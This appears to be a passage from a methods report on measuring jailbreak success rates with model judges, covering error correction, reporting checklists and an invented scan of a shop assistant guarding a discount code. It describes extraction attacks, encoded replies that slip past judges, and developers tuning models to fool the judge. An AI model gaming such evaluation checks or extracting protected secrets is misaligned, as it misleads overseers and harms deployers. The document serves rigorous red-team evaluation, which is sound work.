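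These calculations suggest that FAR.AI's count of universal jailbreaks is too low. Timm and colleagues acknowledge that their testing may have produced more jailbreaks than the judge recognised. The size of the undercount is uncertain because their error rates come from a sample they partly balanced by verdict.

### Testing a published margin of error

Few papers on jailbreaking try to calculate how much the judge's errors affect their results. Rahman, Rohde and colleagues (2026), in *ATTCK-R*, do, and conclude that their ASRs have a margin of error of about ±0.025. They compared their judge with human labels on 279 conversations:

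| | Human: violation | Human: no violation |
|---|---|---|
| **Judge: violation** | 104 | 15 |
| **Judge: no violation** | 18 | 142 |

The judge missed 18 of 122 violations (15%) and flagged 15 of 157 harmless conversations (9.6%), which the team rounded up to 12% to be cautious. They then applied the Rogan-Gladen formula to their average ASR of 0.706. The paper gives the result as 0.70, with a range from 0.68 to 0.73, but the numbers in the equation give a different answer:

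(0.706 − 0.12) / (1 − 0.12 − 0.15) = 0.586 / 0.73 = 0.80

The correction therefore raises the rate by almost ten points, four times the stated margin. With the unrounded error rates, the corrected figure is 0.81. Uncertainty in those error rates alone gives an interval from about 0.74 to 0.87, which doesn't contain the original 0.706.

Even 0.80 is not a reliable estimate, because the team measured the error rates on a different task. The team counted any violation, mild or severe, as a success in the validation, but in the experiments an attack succeeds only if the judge reports a severe violation. The judge could be good at spotting violations but poor at grading their severity, and readers couldn't tell from the table.

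The experiments also count an attack as successful if any turn of the conversation gets a severe verdict, so each additional turn is another chance for a false alarm. The paper puts the chance of a false severe verdict at about 5%. If that rate applies to each turn and the errors are independent, 34% of eight-turn conversations would be counted as successful attacks even if the target never complied. Rahman and colleagues describe their bounds as first-order estimates and say that judge errors are probably correlated. They also note that the judge's verdicts steer the attack, so its mistakes can change the conversation as well as the score.

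The paper argues that its comparisons are sound because the smallest gap between two methods, 0.034, is larger than the 0.025 margin. If the judge makes the same errors on both methods, the real gap is even larger, at 0.034 / 0.73 = 0.047. But if both methods had a true rate of 0.80, a judge that caught just over four percentage points more of one method's successes would produce the whole 0.034 gap. The 122 labelled violations, split between several pairings of models, are far too few to rule out such a difference in the judge's accuracy.

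### Two equally safe systems

Chouldechova and colleagues constructed a case in which half of the attacks succeed on each system, but the judge reports a success rate of 46% for system A and 60% for system B. The judge's J is 0.6 on both systems, with a specificity of 84% on A and 70% on B.

With each system's own error rates, the correction works. For A it gives (0.46 − 0.16) / 0.6, and for B (0.60 − 0.30) / 0.6, both 50%. If the tester has labels only from A and uses them for both systems, the estimate for B becomes (0.60 − 0.16) / 0.6, or 73%. The table adds intervals for a scan with 1,000 attempts on each system and 150 labelled successes and 150 labelled failures in each calibration set:

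| Method | System A | System B | B minus A, in points | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raw ASR | 46% | 60% | 14 | 10 to 18 |
| Corrected with A's error rates for both | 50% | 73% | 23 | 15 to 31 |
| Corrected with each system's own error rates | 50% | 50% | 0 | −13 to 13 |

When two systems are corrected with the same error rates, the false-positive rate cancels out and the corrected gap is the raw gap divided by J. This is right if the judge's error rates really are the same for both systems, since a weak judge shrinks real differences. But if the gap exists only because the judge's error rates differ between the systems, dividing by J makes the false difference larger. Pooling the labels from both systems wouldn't help, because J would still be 0.6 and the corrected gap would still be 23 points.

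Separate labels give the right answer here, but the interval is ±13 points. Even with 2,000 attempts and 600 labels, this study could detect only large differences between the systems.

Judge errors can also distort comparisons between attacks. An attack will look stronger than it is if it produces more replies that the judge wrongly marks as successes. Chouldechova and colleagues suggest that attacks which add strings of nonsense to a prompt may confuse the target into rambling replies, which judges are prone to mark as successes. In the study of sampling settings by Huang and colleagues, the judge flagged some responses that contained only special tokens and no readable text, and the researchers had to filter them out.

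### Low J and a reversed comparison

*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) found that a shared correction can also reverse the result of a real comparison. The study used MMLU-Pro, a set of multiple-choice questions with known answers, so the reference labels were objective. Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B answered the questions, and two larger models judged their reasoning with the final answer letter removed.

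In biology, Gemma was truly better, with 76.6% of its answers correct against 71.8% for Qwen. But the judge Mistral Large accepted only 75% of Gemma's correct answers and 99% of Qwen's. These are the estimates of Gemma's lead, in percentage points, with 95% intervals:

| Method | Judge: Mistral Large | Judge: Gemma 4 31B |
|---|---|---|
| True difference | +4.8 | +4.8 |
| Raw judge scores | −12.7 (−17.3 to −7.9) | −11.5 (−16.5 to −6.3) |
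| Rogan-Gladen, Qwen's labels for both | −33.0 (−49.3 to −19.4) | −21.8 (−34.1 to −11.7) |
| Rogan-Gladen, separate labels | −0.2 (−63.5 to +52.8) | −6.6 (−64.1 to +34.6) |

The shared correction gave the wrong winner with both judges, and its intervals excluded the true value by a wide margin. With Mistral Large, it lowered Gemma's estimated accuracy from a raw 70% to 24%. Using separate labels fixed the overconfidence but made the intervals too wide to use, because the judge's J on Gemma's answers was only 0.09. When J is that low, the verdicts contain almost no information, and dividing by J mostly enlarges the noise.

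The same can happen in a security scan. For the encoding attacks on target B, J was 0.34, estimated from 50 labelled successes and 50 labelled failures. If the judge scored 1,000 such attempts and reported a success rate of 27%, the corrected rate would be 50%, with an interval from 25% to 75%.

Fiedler recommends checking two numbers before trusting a correction: J for each model and the difference in J between the models (ΔJ). Both clearly indicated a problem on the benchmark's biology questions. They looked better on the mathematics questions, with J at 0.40 and 0.52 for Mistral Large and an interval for ΔJ that included zero. The two models were only 0.3 points apart in mathematics, yet the shared correction put Gemma 8.9 points behind, with an interval from −15.6 to −3.0. Fiedler therefore uses ΔJ only as a warning sign, since an interval that includes zero does not show that the comparison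 is sound.

The constructed case of the two equally safe systems exposes another gap in this check. There, ΔJ is exactly zero and the shared correction is still wrong by 23 points, because the judge's higher sensitivity on one system offsets its lower specificity. Testers should compare sensitivity and specificity separately. Fiedler's own formula for the bias does this. If model A is corrected with error rates from model B, the estimate for A is off by:

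bias = [ θ × (Se_A − Se_B) − (1 − θ) × (Sp_A − Sp_B) ] / J_B

where θ is the true rate for A. In Fiedler's data most answers were correct, so differences in sensitivity mattered more. In a scan of a well-defended model, it is the other way round. At a true success rate of 5% and a J of 0.82, a specificity just two points lower on the new target adds 2.3 points to the estimate, nearly half of the true rate. A 20-point change in sensitivity would move it by only 1.2 points.

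### Prediction-powered inference

The human labels in a calibration set also measure the success rate directly, if they come from a random sample of the target's responses. The Rogan-Gladen estimator ignores this and uses them only to learn the judge's error rates. Prediction-powered inference (PPI), introduced by Angelopoulos and colleagues in 2023, starts from the judge's rate on the whole scan and subtracts the amount by which the judge was too high on the labelled sample:

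PPI estimate = ASR in the scan − (ASR in the labelled sample − human rate in the labelled sample)

Suppose the scan has an ASR of 18%. In a separate random sample of 300 responses, the judge marked 20% as successful and people marked 16%. The judge's rate was four points too high, so the corrected ASR estimate is 14%.

A refinement called PPI++ starts from the human labels and uses the judge only to adjust them:

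PPI++ estimate = human rate in the labelled sample + λ × (ASR in the scan − ASR in the labelled sample)

The judge flagged fewer responses in the scan than in the labelled sample, which suggests that the sample happened to contain too many successes. The weight λ determines how far to act on this. Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation*, derive the value that gives the smallest variance, which can be written as:

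λ = n/(n + m) × J × θ(1 − θ) / [p(1 − p)]

with m as the number of labelled responses. With the judge from the worked case, λ is about 0.53 and the estimate is 16% + 0.53 × (18% − 20%), or 14.9%. If J is close to zero, so is λ, and the estimate falls back on the human labels. The Rogan-Gladen estimator does the opposite, dividing by J and becoming more erratic as the judge gets worse.

Chen and colleagues prove that PPI has a smaller variance than the Rogan-Gladen estimator in large samples, and that for yes-or-no labels, PPI++ with the best λ is as precise as any method can be under the same assumptions. Their variance formulas give these margins for a scan of 1,000 attempts plus a random labelled sample:

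| Method | Judge with J of 0.82, 300 labels, true rate 14.6% | Judge with J of 0.34, 100 labels, true rate 50% |
|---|---|---|
| Rogan-Gladen | ±4.5 points | ±25 points |
| Human labels alone | ±4.0 | ±9.8 |
| PPI | ±3.8 | ±10.7 |
| PPI++ | ±3.0 | ±9.1 |

In both cases, reporting the human labels alone would have been better than using the Rogan-Gladen estimator. Lee and colleagues find that, when a scan is large enough for its own sampling error to be negligible and the judge's sensitivity and specificity are equal, both must exceed a threshold before their method can beat the labels alone. That threshold is about 85% at a true rate of 50%, and higher at any other rate. The judge in the first column is accurate enough to beat the labels alone in a much larger scan, but not in one of 1,000 attempts.

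Lee and colleagues also tested seven current models as judges on Chatbot Arena, where people vote on which of two answers is better. None met the condition there, but GPT-4.1-mini met it on AlpacaEval, another benchmark. The better approach therefore depends on the task as well as the judge.

PPI++ also did best in Fiedler's comparison. In biology it correctly put Gemma ahead, by 14.9 points with Mistral Large and 13.7 with the other judge, using the same total number of labels as the shared correction. Both figures are well above the true lead of 4.8 points, and the interval with Mistral Large, from 5.9 to 23.7, narrowly excludes it. In mathematics, PPI++'s estimates were within about a point of the true values. Fiedler advises making a weaker claim, whatever the method, when the judge is as poor as the one in biology.

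### Reusing labels from another model

PPI and PPI++ need labels from the target under test, which are the expensive part of the work. A company that scans a new model every month would rather label once and reuse the judge's error rates.

Lee and colleagues argue for the Rogan-Gladen estimator because labelled sets are usually older than the scans they are used to correct, and the true success rate may have changed since. The estimator is unaffected by that change as long as the judge's sensitivity and specificity stay the same. PPI is affected because it reuses the difference between the judge's rate and the true rate in the labelled set. In Gao's data, the HarmBench classifier overestimated the success rate by 7.6 points. Reusing that difference on a target with a true rate of 5% and an ASR of 20.1% would give an estimate of 12.4%. Lee and colleagues consider the assumption of constant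 error rates mild and realistic, since testers normally use the same judge with the same instructions each time.

Fiedler accepts the mathematics but doubts the assumption, and argues that sharing labels between models "cannot be a default design choice". Fiedler also shows that switching to PPI++ would not avoid the problem, because if PPI++ takes its labels from another model, λ has to equal 1/J for the estimate to be right, which turns PPI++ into the Rogan-Gladen estimator. Any method that shares error rates has to divide by J, because the judge has shrunk the differences by that factor. In Fiedler's simulations with a J of 0.3 for the first model, the shared correction did worse than the raw scores once J reached 0.6 for the second.

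The two papers disagree about what a tester may assume before checking, but they are closer than they first appear. In an appendix, Lee and colleagues concede that the judge's error rates might change with the length or style of a response, or with the type of prompt. They suggest measuring the errors separately for groups such as short and long responses, correcting each group and combining the results. That would help if the tester knew which features mattered.

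For security scans, the evidence favours Fiedler. A judge's error rates can change with the responses it grades, even if its instructions stay the same, and new models and attacks bring new kinds of response. Chouldechova and colleagues describe a hypothetical judge, but a real one repeatedly mistook Claude 2.1's safe replies for harmful ones.

A small check on the new target is also weak evidence that the judge's specificity is unchanged. Suppose a tester labels 150 failures from each target and finds a specificity of 94% on both. The true values could still differ by five points in either direction, enough to shift a corrected rate of 5% by about six points. Reliably detecting a two-point difference would take around 2,500 labelled failures from each target, far more labels than estimating the new target's success rate directly.

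Old labels are still useful for choosing a judge, planning how many new labels to collect, and making a rough first estimate. If the rate will support a decision or a claim that one model is safer than another, it is better to collect new labels on a few hundred randomly sampled responses from each target. PPI++ can combine these labels with the judge's verdicts. A tester who can't afford new labels can repeat the correction with a range of plausible error rates for the judge. In the worked case, the corrected rate of 14.6% becomes 17.6% if the judge's specificity on the new target is 97%, and 10.3% if it is 90%.

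## Disclosing the study: rules from diagnostic accuracy research and AI evaluation

Unless the tester describes the study, readers can't tell whether the labellers behind a corrected success rate of 14.6% worked blind or could see the judge's verdicts. Researchers who evaluate medical tests face the same problem and have a checklist for it called STARD (Standards for Reporting of Diagnostic Accuracy). Two dozen journals published the first version in 2003. It had 25 items, according to *Has the STARD statement improved the quality of reporting*, a study of the journal European Radiology. In October 2015 Bossuyt and colleagues replaced it with STARD 2015, which has 30 items.

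### The reasons behind the main items

Some of the 30 items, such as eligibility criteria and funding, would suit any medical study. Others deal with errors typical of accuracy studies. *STARD 2015 guidelines for reporting diagnostic accuracy studies* (Cohen, Korevaar and colleagues, 2016) gives the reason for each item.

A diagnostic accuracy study should include a flow diagram showing how many patients were at each stage and why any dropped out. In up to 26% of diagnostic studies, some patients never get the reference standard, often because it is invasive. The diagram shows who is missing and gives readers the right denominators. In a scan, attempts take the place of patients, and they drop out when they time out, when the judge can't score the response, or when nobody labels it.

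If a test produces a number, authors should give the cutoff for a positive result and say whether they chose it before seeing the data. Choosing the best cutoff afterwards makes the test look more accurate than it is, especially in small studies. Choosing the best of several versions of a judge has the same effect. Suppose three versions are each 80% accurate and make independent errors. If a tester keeps the one that scores best on 50 labelled responses, its measured accuracy will be about 85% on average.

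STARD doesn't require blinding, but it does require authors to report whether the people who read the test knew the reference result, and whether the people who set the reference knew the test result. Knowledge in either direction can raise agreement artificially. An LLM judge can also see information that could inflate agreement. Reynolds (2026), in *Adversarial Pragmatics for AI Safety Evaluation*, describes a pilot in which a model judged 54 outputs, 18 of them its own, while it could see the expected behaviour. The judge still didn't match Reynolds's label on any of the outputs that Reynolds had labelled as risky. Because Reynolds disclosed the setup, readers can see that the judge failed under favourable conditions.

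Some results are neither positive nor negative. Cohen and colleagues cite medical tests where up to 40% of results are unclear. Leaving these results out biases the accuracy figures unless they occur at random. Authors can show how much this matters by calculating accuracy twice, counting all unclear results first as errors and then as correct.

STARD also calls for the full two-by-two table, preferably in whole numbers. One of its examples comes from a study of whether pain on driving over speed bumps is a sign of appendicitis:

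| | Appendicitis | No appendicitis |
|---|---|---|
| **Pain over speed bumps** | 33 | 21 |
| **No pain** | 1 | 9 |

Readers can calculate from these four numbers that the sign has a sensitivity of 97% and a specificity of 30%, and that 53% of the patients had appendicitis. They can also check the study's arithmetic, which matters because mistakes in calculating sensitivity and specificity "are not rare", according to Cohen and colleagues. The error in Rahman and colleagues' correction shows that jailbreak research needs the same check.

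Another item covers how severe the disease was in patients who had it. In one study that Cohen and colleagues cite, exercise tests detected 39% of patients with one diseased coronary vessel, 58% of those with two and 77% of those with three. Comparing very ill patients with healthy volunteers therefore makes a test look better than it would in a clinic. A tester makes the same mistake by validating a judge on blatant jailbreaks and plain refusals, then using it on half-compliant replies.

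### The AI extension

In September 2025 Sounderajah, Guni and colleagues published *The STARD-AI reporting guideline for diagnostic accuracy studies using artificial intelligence*. Its 40 numbered items appear in *The STARD-AI (Standards for Reporting of Diagnostic accuracy-Artificial Intelligence) checklist*, which one research team filled in for a model that analyses sound. Many of its additions to STARD concern data and software. Authors should say who labelled the data and how experienced they were, how they developed the AI test and on which samples, and whether the data match the patients who will get the test. They should also declare commercial interests, describe any restrictions on reusing the data and code, and say whether they store the test's outputs for auditing.

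Nearly all of this applies to a model-based judge. The item on development would have helped readers of Gao's comparison, where one of the four judges was a classifier built by the same people who had collected the labelled responses.

### Whether STARD improved reporting

The first version had a small effect. Bossuyt and colleagues cite evaluations in which the average article reported 1.4 more items after 2003 than before (95% interval 0.7 to 2.2). They conclude that a list alone is not enough.

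Reporting was still incomplete under the 2015 version. *Adherence to the Standards for Reporting of Diagnostic Accuracy (STARD) 2015 Guidelines* examined 74 studies of emergency ultrasound, which reported an average of 19.7 of the 30 items. The most complete study reported 25.8, with partial credit for some items. Only five of the 74 mentioned following STARD.

Making the checklist compulsory may work better. *Has the quality of reporting improved* compared 39 articles that the journal Radiology published in 2015 with 27 from 2019, after the journal had made STARD mandatory:

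| Item | 2015 | 2019 |
|---|---|---|
| Study objectives and hypotheses | 31% | 59% |
| How the authors sampled patients | 56% | 93% |
| Where and when they found patients | 56% | 63% |
| Eligibility criteria | 82% | 85% |

The first two gains are large, but the other two could easily be due to chance in samples this small. The study had no comparison journal, so other changes at the journal over the four years may also have contributed. Despite the gains, 41% of the 2019 articles left out an item the journal required.

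### Rating the risk of bias

A study can follow STARD perfectly and still be bad. If the labellers saw all of the judge's verdicts and the paper reports this, it meets the reporting requirement, but the judge's measured accuracy is still too high. Medical reviewers use a separate tool, QUADAS, to rate how far they can trust a study's results.

QUADAS-2 has four domains: patient selection, the index test, the reference standard, and flow and timing. *Identifying sinonasal inverted papilloma by machine learning*, a review that used the tool, explains how each domain is rated. The reviewer answers a few questions, and if every answer is yes, the risk of bias is low. If any answer is no, bias is possible, and the reviewer has to decide how serious it is. If the paper doesn't give enough information, the risk is uncertain. Another review, *Automated Analysis of Pelvic Radiographs for Hip Dysplasia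 Screening Using Artificial Intelligence*, found that not setting a cutoff in advance was one of the most common weaknesses in AI studies.

The successor, *Quadas-3*, came out in February 2026. The University of Bristol lists the tool's domains as participants, index test, target condition and analysis. Reviewers first describe the ideal study for their question, then compare the real study with it. They also rate each estimate separately instead of rating the study as a whole.

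Rating each estimate separately would suit security scans. For example, a reviewer could trust the precision calculated for StrongREJECT from Schwinn and colleagues' labels, but not a sensitivity calculated from the same labels. The ideal study of a scan might have two qualified people label every response by the written criterion without seeing the judge's verdicts. A study that takes a shortcut, such as labelling only a sample, would need to give a reason to think that the shortcut doesn't change the result.

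### STARD items in a security scan

The numbers in the first column are those of the STARD 2015 items:

| Item | Equivalent in a scan | Error it exposes |
|---|---|---|
| Intended use (3) | The decision that the rate should support | A rate from a deliberately sensitive judge, used to rank models |
| Choice of participants (6–9) | How and when the tester chose the goals and prompts | Goals that break no policy, or prompts that the tester kept because they had worked before |
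| Index test (10a) | The judge's model version, instructions and temperature | Two judges with the same name and different rates |
| Reference standard (10b, 11) | The labellers' instructions and expertise | Differences of definition that look like judge errors |
| Cutoffs (12a, 12b) | The score that counts as a success, and when the tester set it | A cutoff chosen to flatter the judge or the target |
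| Blinding (13a, 13b) | What the judge and the labellers could see | Agreement that comes from copying |
| Indeterminate and missing results (15, 16) | Timeouts, blocked requests, unscored replies and unclear labels | A rate that depends on how the scanner treats errors |
| Sample size (18) | The planned number of labels, and the reason for it | A sensitivity based on a handful of successes |
| Flow (19) | Counts from attempts sent to responses labelled | Wrong denominators, or missing weights in a sample balanced by verdict |
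| Severity and alternatives (21a, 21b) | How blatant the successes were, and the types of failure | A judge tested only on easy responses |
| Cross tabulation (23) | The four counts for each attack and target | High agreement from a judge that misses every success |
| Precision of estimates (24) | Intervals that include the judge's errors | A narrow interval around a wrong rate |
| Funding (30) | Who paid, and who built the judge and the target | A company that grades its own product |

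STARD is an imperfect match for LLM scans. It has an item on the time between the two tests because a patient's illness can change in the meantime, but this hardly matters in a scan, where a saved response stays the same. STARD also has no item for retries. Doctors don't usually repeat a test on the same patient until it comes out positive, but many attacks do something close to that, so a scan report also needs the number of tries per goal and the stopping rule.

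### A completed report for 1,000 attempts

This invented example returns to the online shop whose assistant has a private discount code.

| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Use | To decide whether the code can stay in the assistant's instructions. Not for comparing models. |
| Success | A single reply lets the attacker recover the complete code, even if the assistant reverses or encodes it. |
| Target | Assistant version 4.2, temperature 0.7, scanned on 2 and 3 November 2026. |
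| Attempts | One on each of 1,000 copies of the assistant, each with a different code. The scanner drew every prompt at random from a library of role-play and encoding attacks. |
| Judge | A general model (exact version and instructions in the appendix). It sees the prompt, the reply and the real code, and answers yes or no. The team fixed its settings before the scan. |
| Labels | Two people labelled 350 replies without seeing the verdicts or each other's labels. Both chose success for 117 and failure for 224. A third person settled the other nine. |
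| Measured ASR | 14.4% (140 of 970). |
| Estimated true success rate | 15.0%, with a 95% interval from 12% to 18%. |
| Judge's errors | Sensitivity 78% (63% to 88%), specificity 96% (95% to 98%). |
| Baseline | 100 plain requests for the code, with every reply read by a person. One succeeded. |
| Limits | Seven of the eight missed successes in the sample were encoded replies. The scan did not test attackers who retry. |
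| Interests | The shop paid for the scan and ran it. |
| Access | Outside auditors can read all prompts, replies and labels at the shop's office. |

The flow of attempts:

| Stage | Attempts |
|---|---|
| Sent | 1,000 |
| No reply, even after one repeat (excluded) | 20 |
| Completed | 980 |
| Blocked by the shop's filter (counted as failures) | 30 |
| Passed to the judge | 950 |
| Judge: success | 140 |
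| Judge: failure | 800 |
| Judge: no verdict | 10 |

The labels:

| | Label: success | Label: failure | Labelled | In the scan |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Judge: success** | 112 | 28 | 140 | 140 |
| **Judge: failure** | 8 | 192 | 200 | 800 |
| **Judge: no verdict** | 3 | 7 | 10 | 10 |

People read every reply that the judge had flagged or couldn't score, plus a random 200 of the 800 it had marked as failures. They found eight successes in that sample, so the judge missed about 32 among all 800. Adding the 112 confirmed successes and the three among the unscored replies gives about 147 out of 980, or 15.0%.

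The measured ASR is close to this estimate only because 28 false alarms and about 32 misses nearly cancel out.

Readers who disagree with the team's choices can use the counts to recalculate the results. If all 20 attempts without a reply had failed, the estimate would be 14.7%, and if all had succeeded, it would be 16.7%. Counting the ten unscored replies as judge errors lowers the sensitivity from 78% to 76%. Neither choice changes the results much here, but readers need the counts to know that.

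### What AI evaluation rules already require

The main US document is AI 800-2, a draft from CAISI, part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* announced the draft on January 30, 2026, and invited comments until March 31. The draft is voluntary and covers automated benchmarks, which are fixed sets of test questions or tasks.

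Princeton University's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026) reviews the draft's reporting practices. Under these, evaluators should quantify uncertainty, consider publishing results for each test item as well as totals, and qualify their claims. The draft lists releasing transcripts as an emerging practice, but the Princeton researchers want it treated as a prerequisite for evaluating an agent's safety. When they had a model check transcripts from a customer service benchmark, the most common violations it found were wrong charges and refunds, which were not visible in the final scores.

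Chouldechova and colleagues show how to qualify a claim. Suppose one jailbreak has an ASR of 65% and another 40%. The judge marked the first as successful more often, which is a fact about the experiment. The claim that the first would also succeed more often on new requests is an inference, which needs representative prompts and a valid judge. Calling it the better attack is a further step, because the success rate may not be the only thing that matters.

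In a companion NIST report on statistics, AI 800-3, Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues (2026) recommend regression models that separate the sources of variation in benchmark scores and estimate how hard each item is. They illustrate the method with 22 LLMs on three benchmarks. The method can give a better interval for a scan with many goals of different difficulty, but fitting a regression to a judge's verdicts alone can't show whether those verdicts are right.

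*Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models*, published in July 2026, does require evidence about the judge. It builds on the NIST draft and comes from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, whose ten members include the US, the UK and the EU. It says outside evaluators should validate automated scoring against human judgments on a representative sample and check the judge for bias. They should also keep the judge's logs and record the model version, provider and settings. If they adjust prompts or settings, they should use different data from those behind the final result.

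The guidance puts red teaming outside its scope, so it doesn't formally apply to security scans. Two of its recommendations would also need changing for scans. The first is to use a representative sample, but a purely representative sample contains few successes when attacks rarely work. In the shop's scan, 350 random replies would have included about 54 successes, whereas choosing replies by verdict yielded 123. The second is to use the same judge for every model, so that differences in judging don't affect the comparison. Using the same judge is necessary but not sufficient, because it can make different errors on different models.

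The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI is less specific. According to the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, an appendix to the code's safety and security chapter requires evaluations to demonstrate internal validity, external validity and reproducibility. An evaluator could hardly show internal validity with a judge of unknown accuracy, but that is an interpretation of the requirement.

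Common practice falls short of the network's guidance. Reynolds compared six existing benchmarks on prompt injection and conflicting instructions, and only one measured its own judge's errors. This omission matters less where a script can reliably check success.

### Objections to fuller disclosure

Evidence from medicine partly supports the concern that checklists become a formality. The team that filled in the STARD-AI checklist left 9 of its 48 entries blank, including sample size, error analysis, and the availability of data and code. For the rest, the team gave only the place in the paper where the information supposedly appears. Even careful readers can disagree about whether a paper reports an item. In the ultrasound study, the kappa for agreement between raters was 0.54.

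A form that requires numbers is harder to fill in without doing the work than one that accepts written descriptions. A two-by-two table can't be completed with a reference to the Methods section, and a reader will notice if the counts don't add up. Reynolds cites an experiment in which researchers gave judges modified definitions of safety. Following these definitions faithfully would have changed more than 15% of the verdicts, but only 5% changed. A report can therefore state an excellent success criterion that its judge largely ignored, and readers can detect this only from the labels.

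Most of the items in the table above are counts or descriptions of method, which don't help attackers the way working jailbreaks and harmful replies can. For example, FAR.AI published figures on its judge's errors on requests about biological and chemical weapons, and those figures would not help someone build such a weapon.

Some companies may need an exception because they use the same model to judge scans and to filter live conversations. Attackers could then use the shop's note that its judge misses encoded replies to get past the filter. In that case, it makes sense to publish the overall error rates and give the breakdown by attack only to auditors and customers under a confidentiality agreement.

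**Developers will tune their models to the judge.** A developer that has the judge's instructions can train a model to produce replies that the judge marks as failed attacks. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science suggests keeping test questions or answers private to reduce the similar risk of models being trained on the test. A tester can likewise withhold the judge's exact instructions from the public but show them to reviewers.

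New labels offer some protection as well. Suppose the shop's supplier tuned the assistant until the judge flagged only 40 replies, 32 of them real successes, while the scored replies still contained 144 real successes in total. The other 112 would now be among the 900 replies marked as failures, and a random sample of 200 from those 900 would contain about 25 successes instead of eight.

Restricting access prevents outsiders from scoring the responses again with another judge, but a third party can do it for them. Defense One (2026) describes a NIST program called AITE, in which data providers submit datasets that the public can't access and developers submit models for testing on them. NIST supplies common metrics and scoring, and planned the first evaluations for August 2026. The same arrangement could work for jailbreaks, with the third party publishing the four counts and keeping the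 prompts private. STARD-AI allows this, since it requires authors to describe restrictions on their data but not to remove them.

**Small teams still need some human labels.** At two minutes per reply, the two labellers in the shop's scan would need about 23 hours between them. RAND found that model graders sometimes matched or beat nonexpert people using less than a thousandth of the time and money, but a team can't find out whether its own judge does as well without some human labels.

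The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science does not say what a team with few resources should do first. For a scan, reading the flagged replies is a good first step. One person could read the shop's 140 flagged replies in under five hours and confirm 112 successes. The report could then state that at least 11% of the 1,000 attempts succeeded, which is true however many successes the judge missed. Reading raw output can also reveal faults in the test. The National Fair Housing Alliance's *Comment Letter on NIST Draft Guidance on Automated Benchmark Evaluations* (2026) reports that manual checks of its housing evaluation found hallucinations and broken prompt templates that the automated scoring had missed.

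### A proposed minimum

Thirty or forty items are too many for most scan reports. *PRISMA-DTA for Abstracts*, a guideline for summaries of medical reviews, gives examples of the STARD items that are specific to accuracy studies: intended use, the reference standard, cutoffs, blinding, missing data and confidence intervals. The proposed list below starts with those items and adds others needed for scans. No standards body has adopted it.

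1. The decision that the rate is meant to support, and who paid for the scan.
2. The success criterion, and whether the rate counts attempts or goals.
3. The target's version and settings, the source of the prompts, the number of tries per goal and the rule for stopping.
4. The judge's version, instructions and cutoff, what it could see, and whether the tester fixed all this before the scan. If the instructions are confidential, the report says who can inspect them.
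5. The number of attempts at each stage, from sent to scored, with errors listed separately.
6. How the tester chose the responses to label, who labelled them and what they could see.
7. The four counts for each pairing of attack and target, with any weights.
8. The measured ASR and the corrected rate, with an interval and the method behind it.

The first five items take almost no effort because the tester already has the information. Items 6 and 7 require labels. A team without any would write "judge not validated on this target" for those two items, report only the measured ASR under item 8, and avoid using it to rank models. If the team has read only the flagged replies, it can add the number of confirmed successes as a minimum.

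## Keeping results valid when the judge or the model changes: rules from medical device software

The shop's report covers version 4.2 of the assistant and one version of the judge, and either can change before the next scan. If the judge's provider updates the model, the published sensitivity of 78% may not hold for the new version. Makers of medical software have the same problem, because an update to a program that reads X-rays can change its accuracy. Regulators have developed rules for such updates.

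### One name, several models

Providers often release several dated versions of a model, called snapshots, under one name. *Chasing Shadows*, a paper by Evertz, Risse and colleagues for the NDSS security conference in February 2026, reviewed 72 papers on language models from eight leading security and software engineering conferences. Readers could not identify the exact model in 53 of them (73.6%), and another nine had the same problem in part of the work. None of the 72 discussed the problem. The papers date from 2023 and 2024, so practice may have improved since.

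The team then tested how much results depend on the model version. They gave models a secret key, told them to keep it private and made about 1,000 attempts to extract it. One snapshot of GPT-3.5 Turbo revealed the key in 4.6% of attempts and the next in 16.1%. The two GPT-4 snapshots revealed it in 9.6% and 8.1% of attempts, a difference that chance could explain. Open-weight models vary too, because people often run them in compressed form. An 8-bit version of CodeLlama 7B had an attack success rate of 14% with one inference engine and 63% with another.

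Judges can change just as much. In another experiment, Evertz and colleagues repeated a study that had used "GPT-4" to detect hateful tweets, with three snapshots that might fit that name. The published figures match a set of 416 tweets, 156 of them labelled as hateful, which makes it possible to work out the share that each snapshot flagged:

| Snapshot | Sensitivity | Specificity | Tweets flagged |
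|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-4-0613 | 82% | 93% | 35% |
| gpt-4-0125-preview | 41% | 99% | 16% |
| gpt-4.1-2025-04-14 | 62% | 95% | 26% |
| Labels | | | 38% |

The second is a snapshot of GPT-4 Turbo and the third of GPT-4.1, so these are arguably three different models. But if a paper specifies only "GPT-4", readers can't tell whether it used the first or the second, and the first caught twice as many hateful tweets. The newer snapshots seem to have applied a stricter definition. GPT-4.1 judged one tweet to be insulting but not to incite hatred. More detailed instructions might have narrowed the gap.

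A correction based on the old error rates would make the result less accurate. If a tester measured the first snapshot's errors and the provider then switched to the second, the Rogan-Gladen estimator would lower the 16% to 12%, further from the labelled rate of 38%.

### Three kinds of evidence

In 2017, the International Medical Device Regulators Forum (IMDRF), a group of national regulators, published N41, a scheme for evaluating software that does a medical job by itself, such as finding tumours in images. It calls for three kinds of evidence. The definitions below follow IMDRF's *Technical Framework for Artificial Intelligence Life Cycle Management* (2026), which quotes N41, and a summary by the Digital Medicine Society (DiMe). The last column applies them to a judge.

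| Evidence | For medical software | For a judge |
|---|---|---|
| Valid clinical association | The output corresponds to a real medical condition | The success criterion corresponds to the harm that people want to prevent |
| Analytical validation | The software processes its input correctly and reliably | The judge applies its rule correctly, and gives the same verdict when it scores a reply again |
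| Clinical validation | The output is meaningful for the intended use and patients | The verdicts match human labels on replies from the attacks and targets in the scan |

A judge can pass one part and fail the others. The list of 37 refusal phrases would easily pass analytical validation because it finds the phrases every time, but the translation attacks showed that a missing refusal is weak evidence of harm.

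The FDA had adopted N41 as guidance but withdrew it on January 7, 2026, according to Sheppard Mullin's *“Deregulation” on the Menu* (2026). McCarty (2026) writes in *CDRH withdraws guidance for clinical evaluation of SaMD* that the move seems to fit a wider relaxation of digital health rules. European Commission guidance still takes the scheme's concepts into account, and IMDRF's April 2026 draft framework relies on the scheme's definitions.

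### Saying what the judge is for

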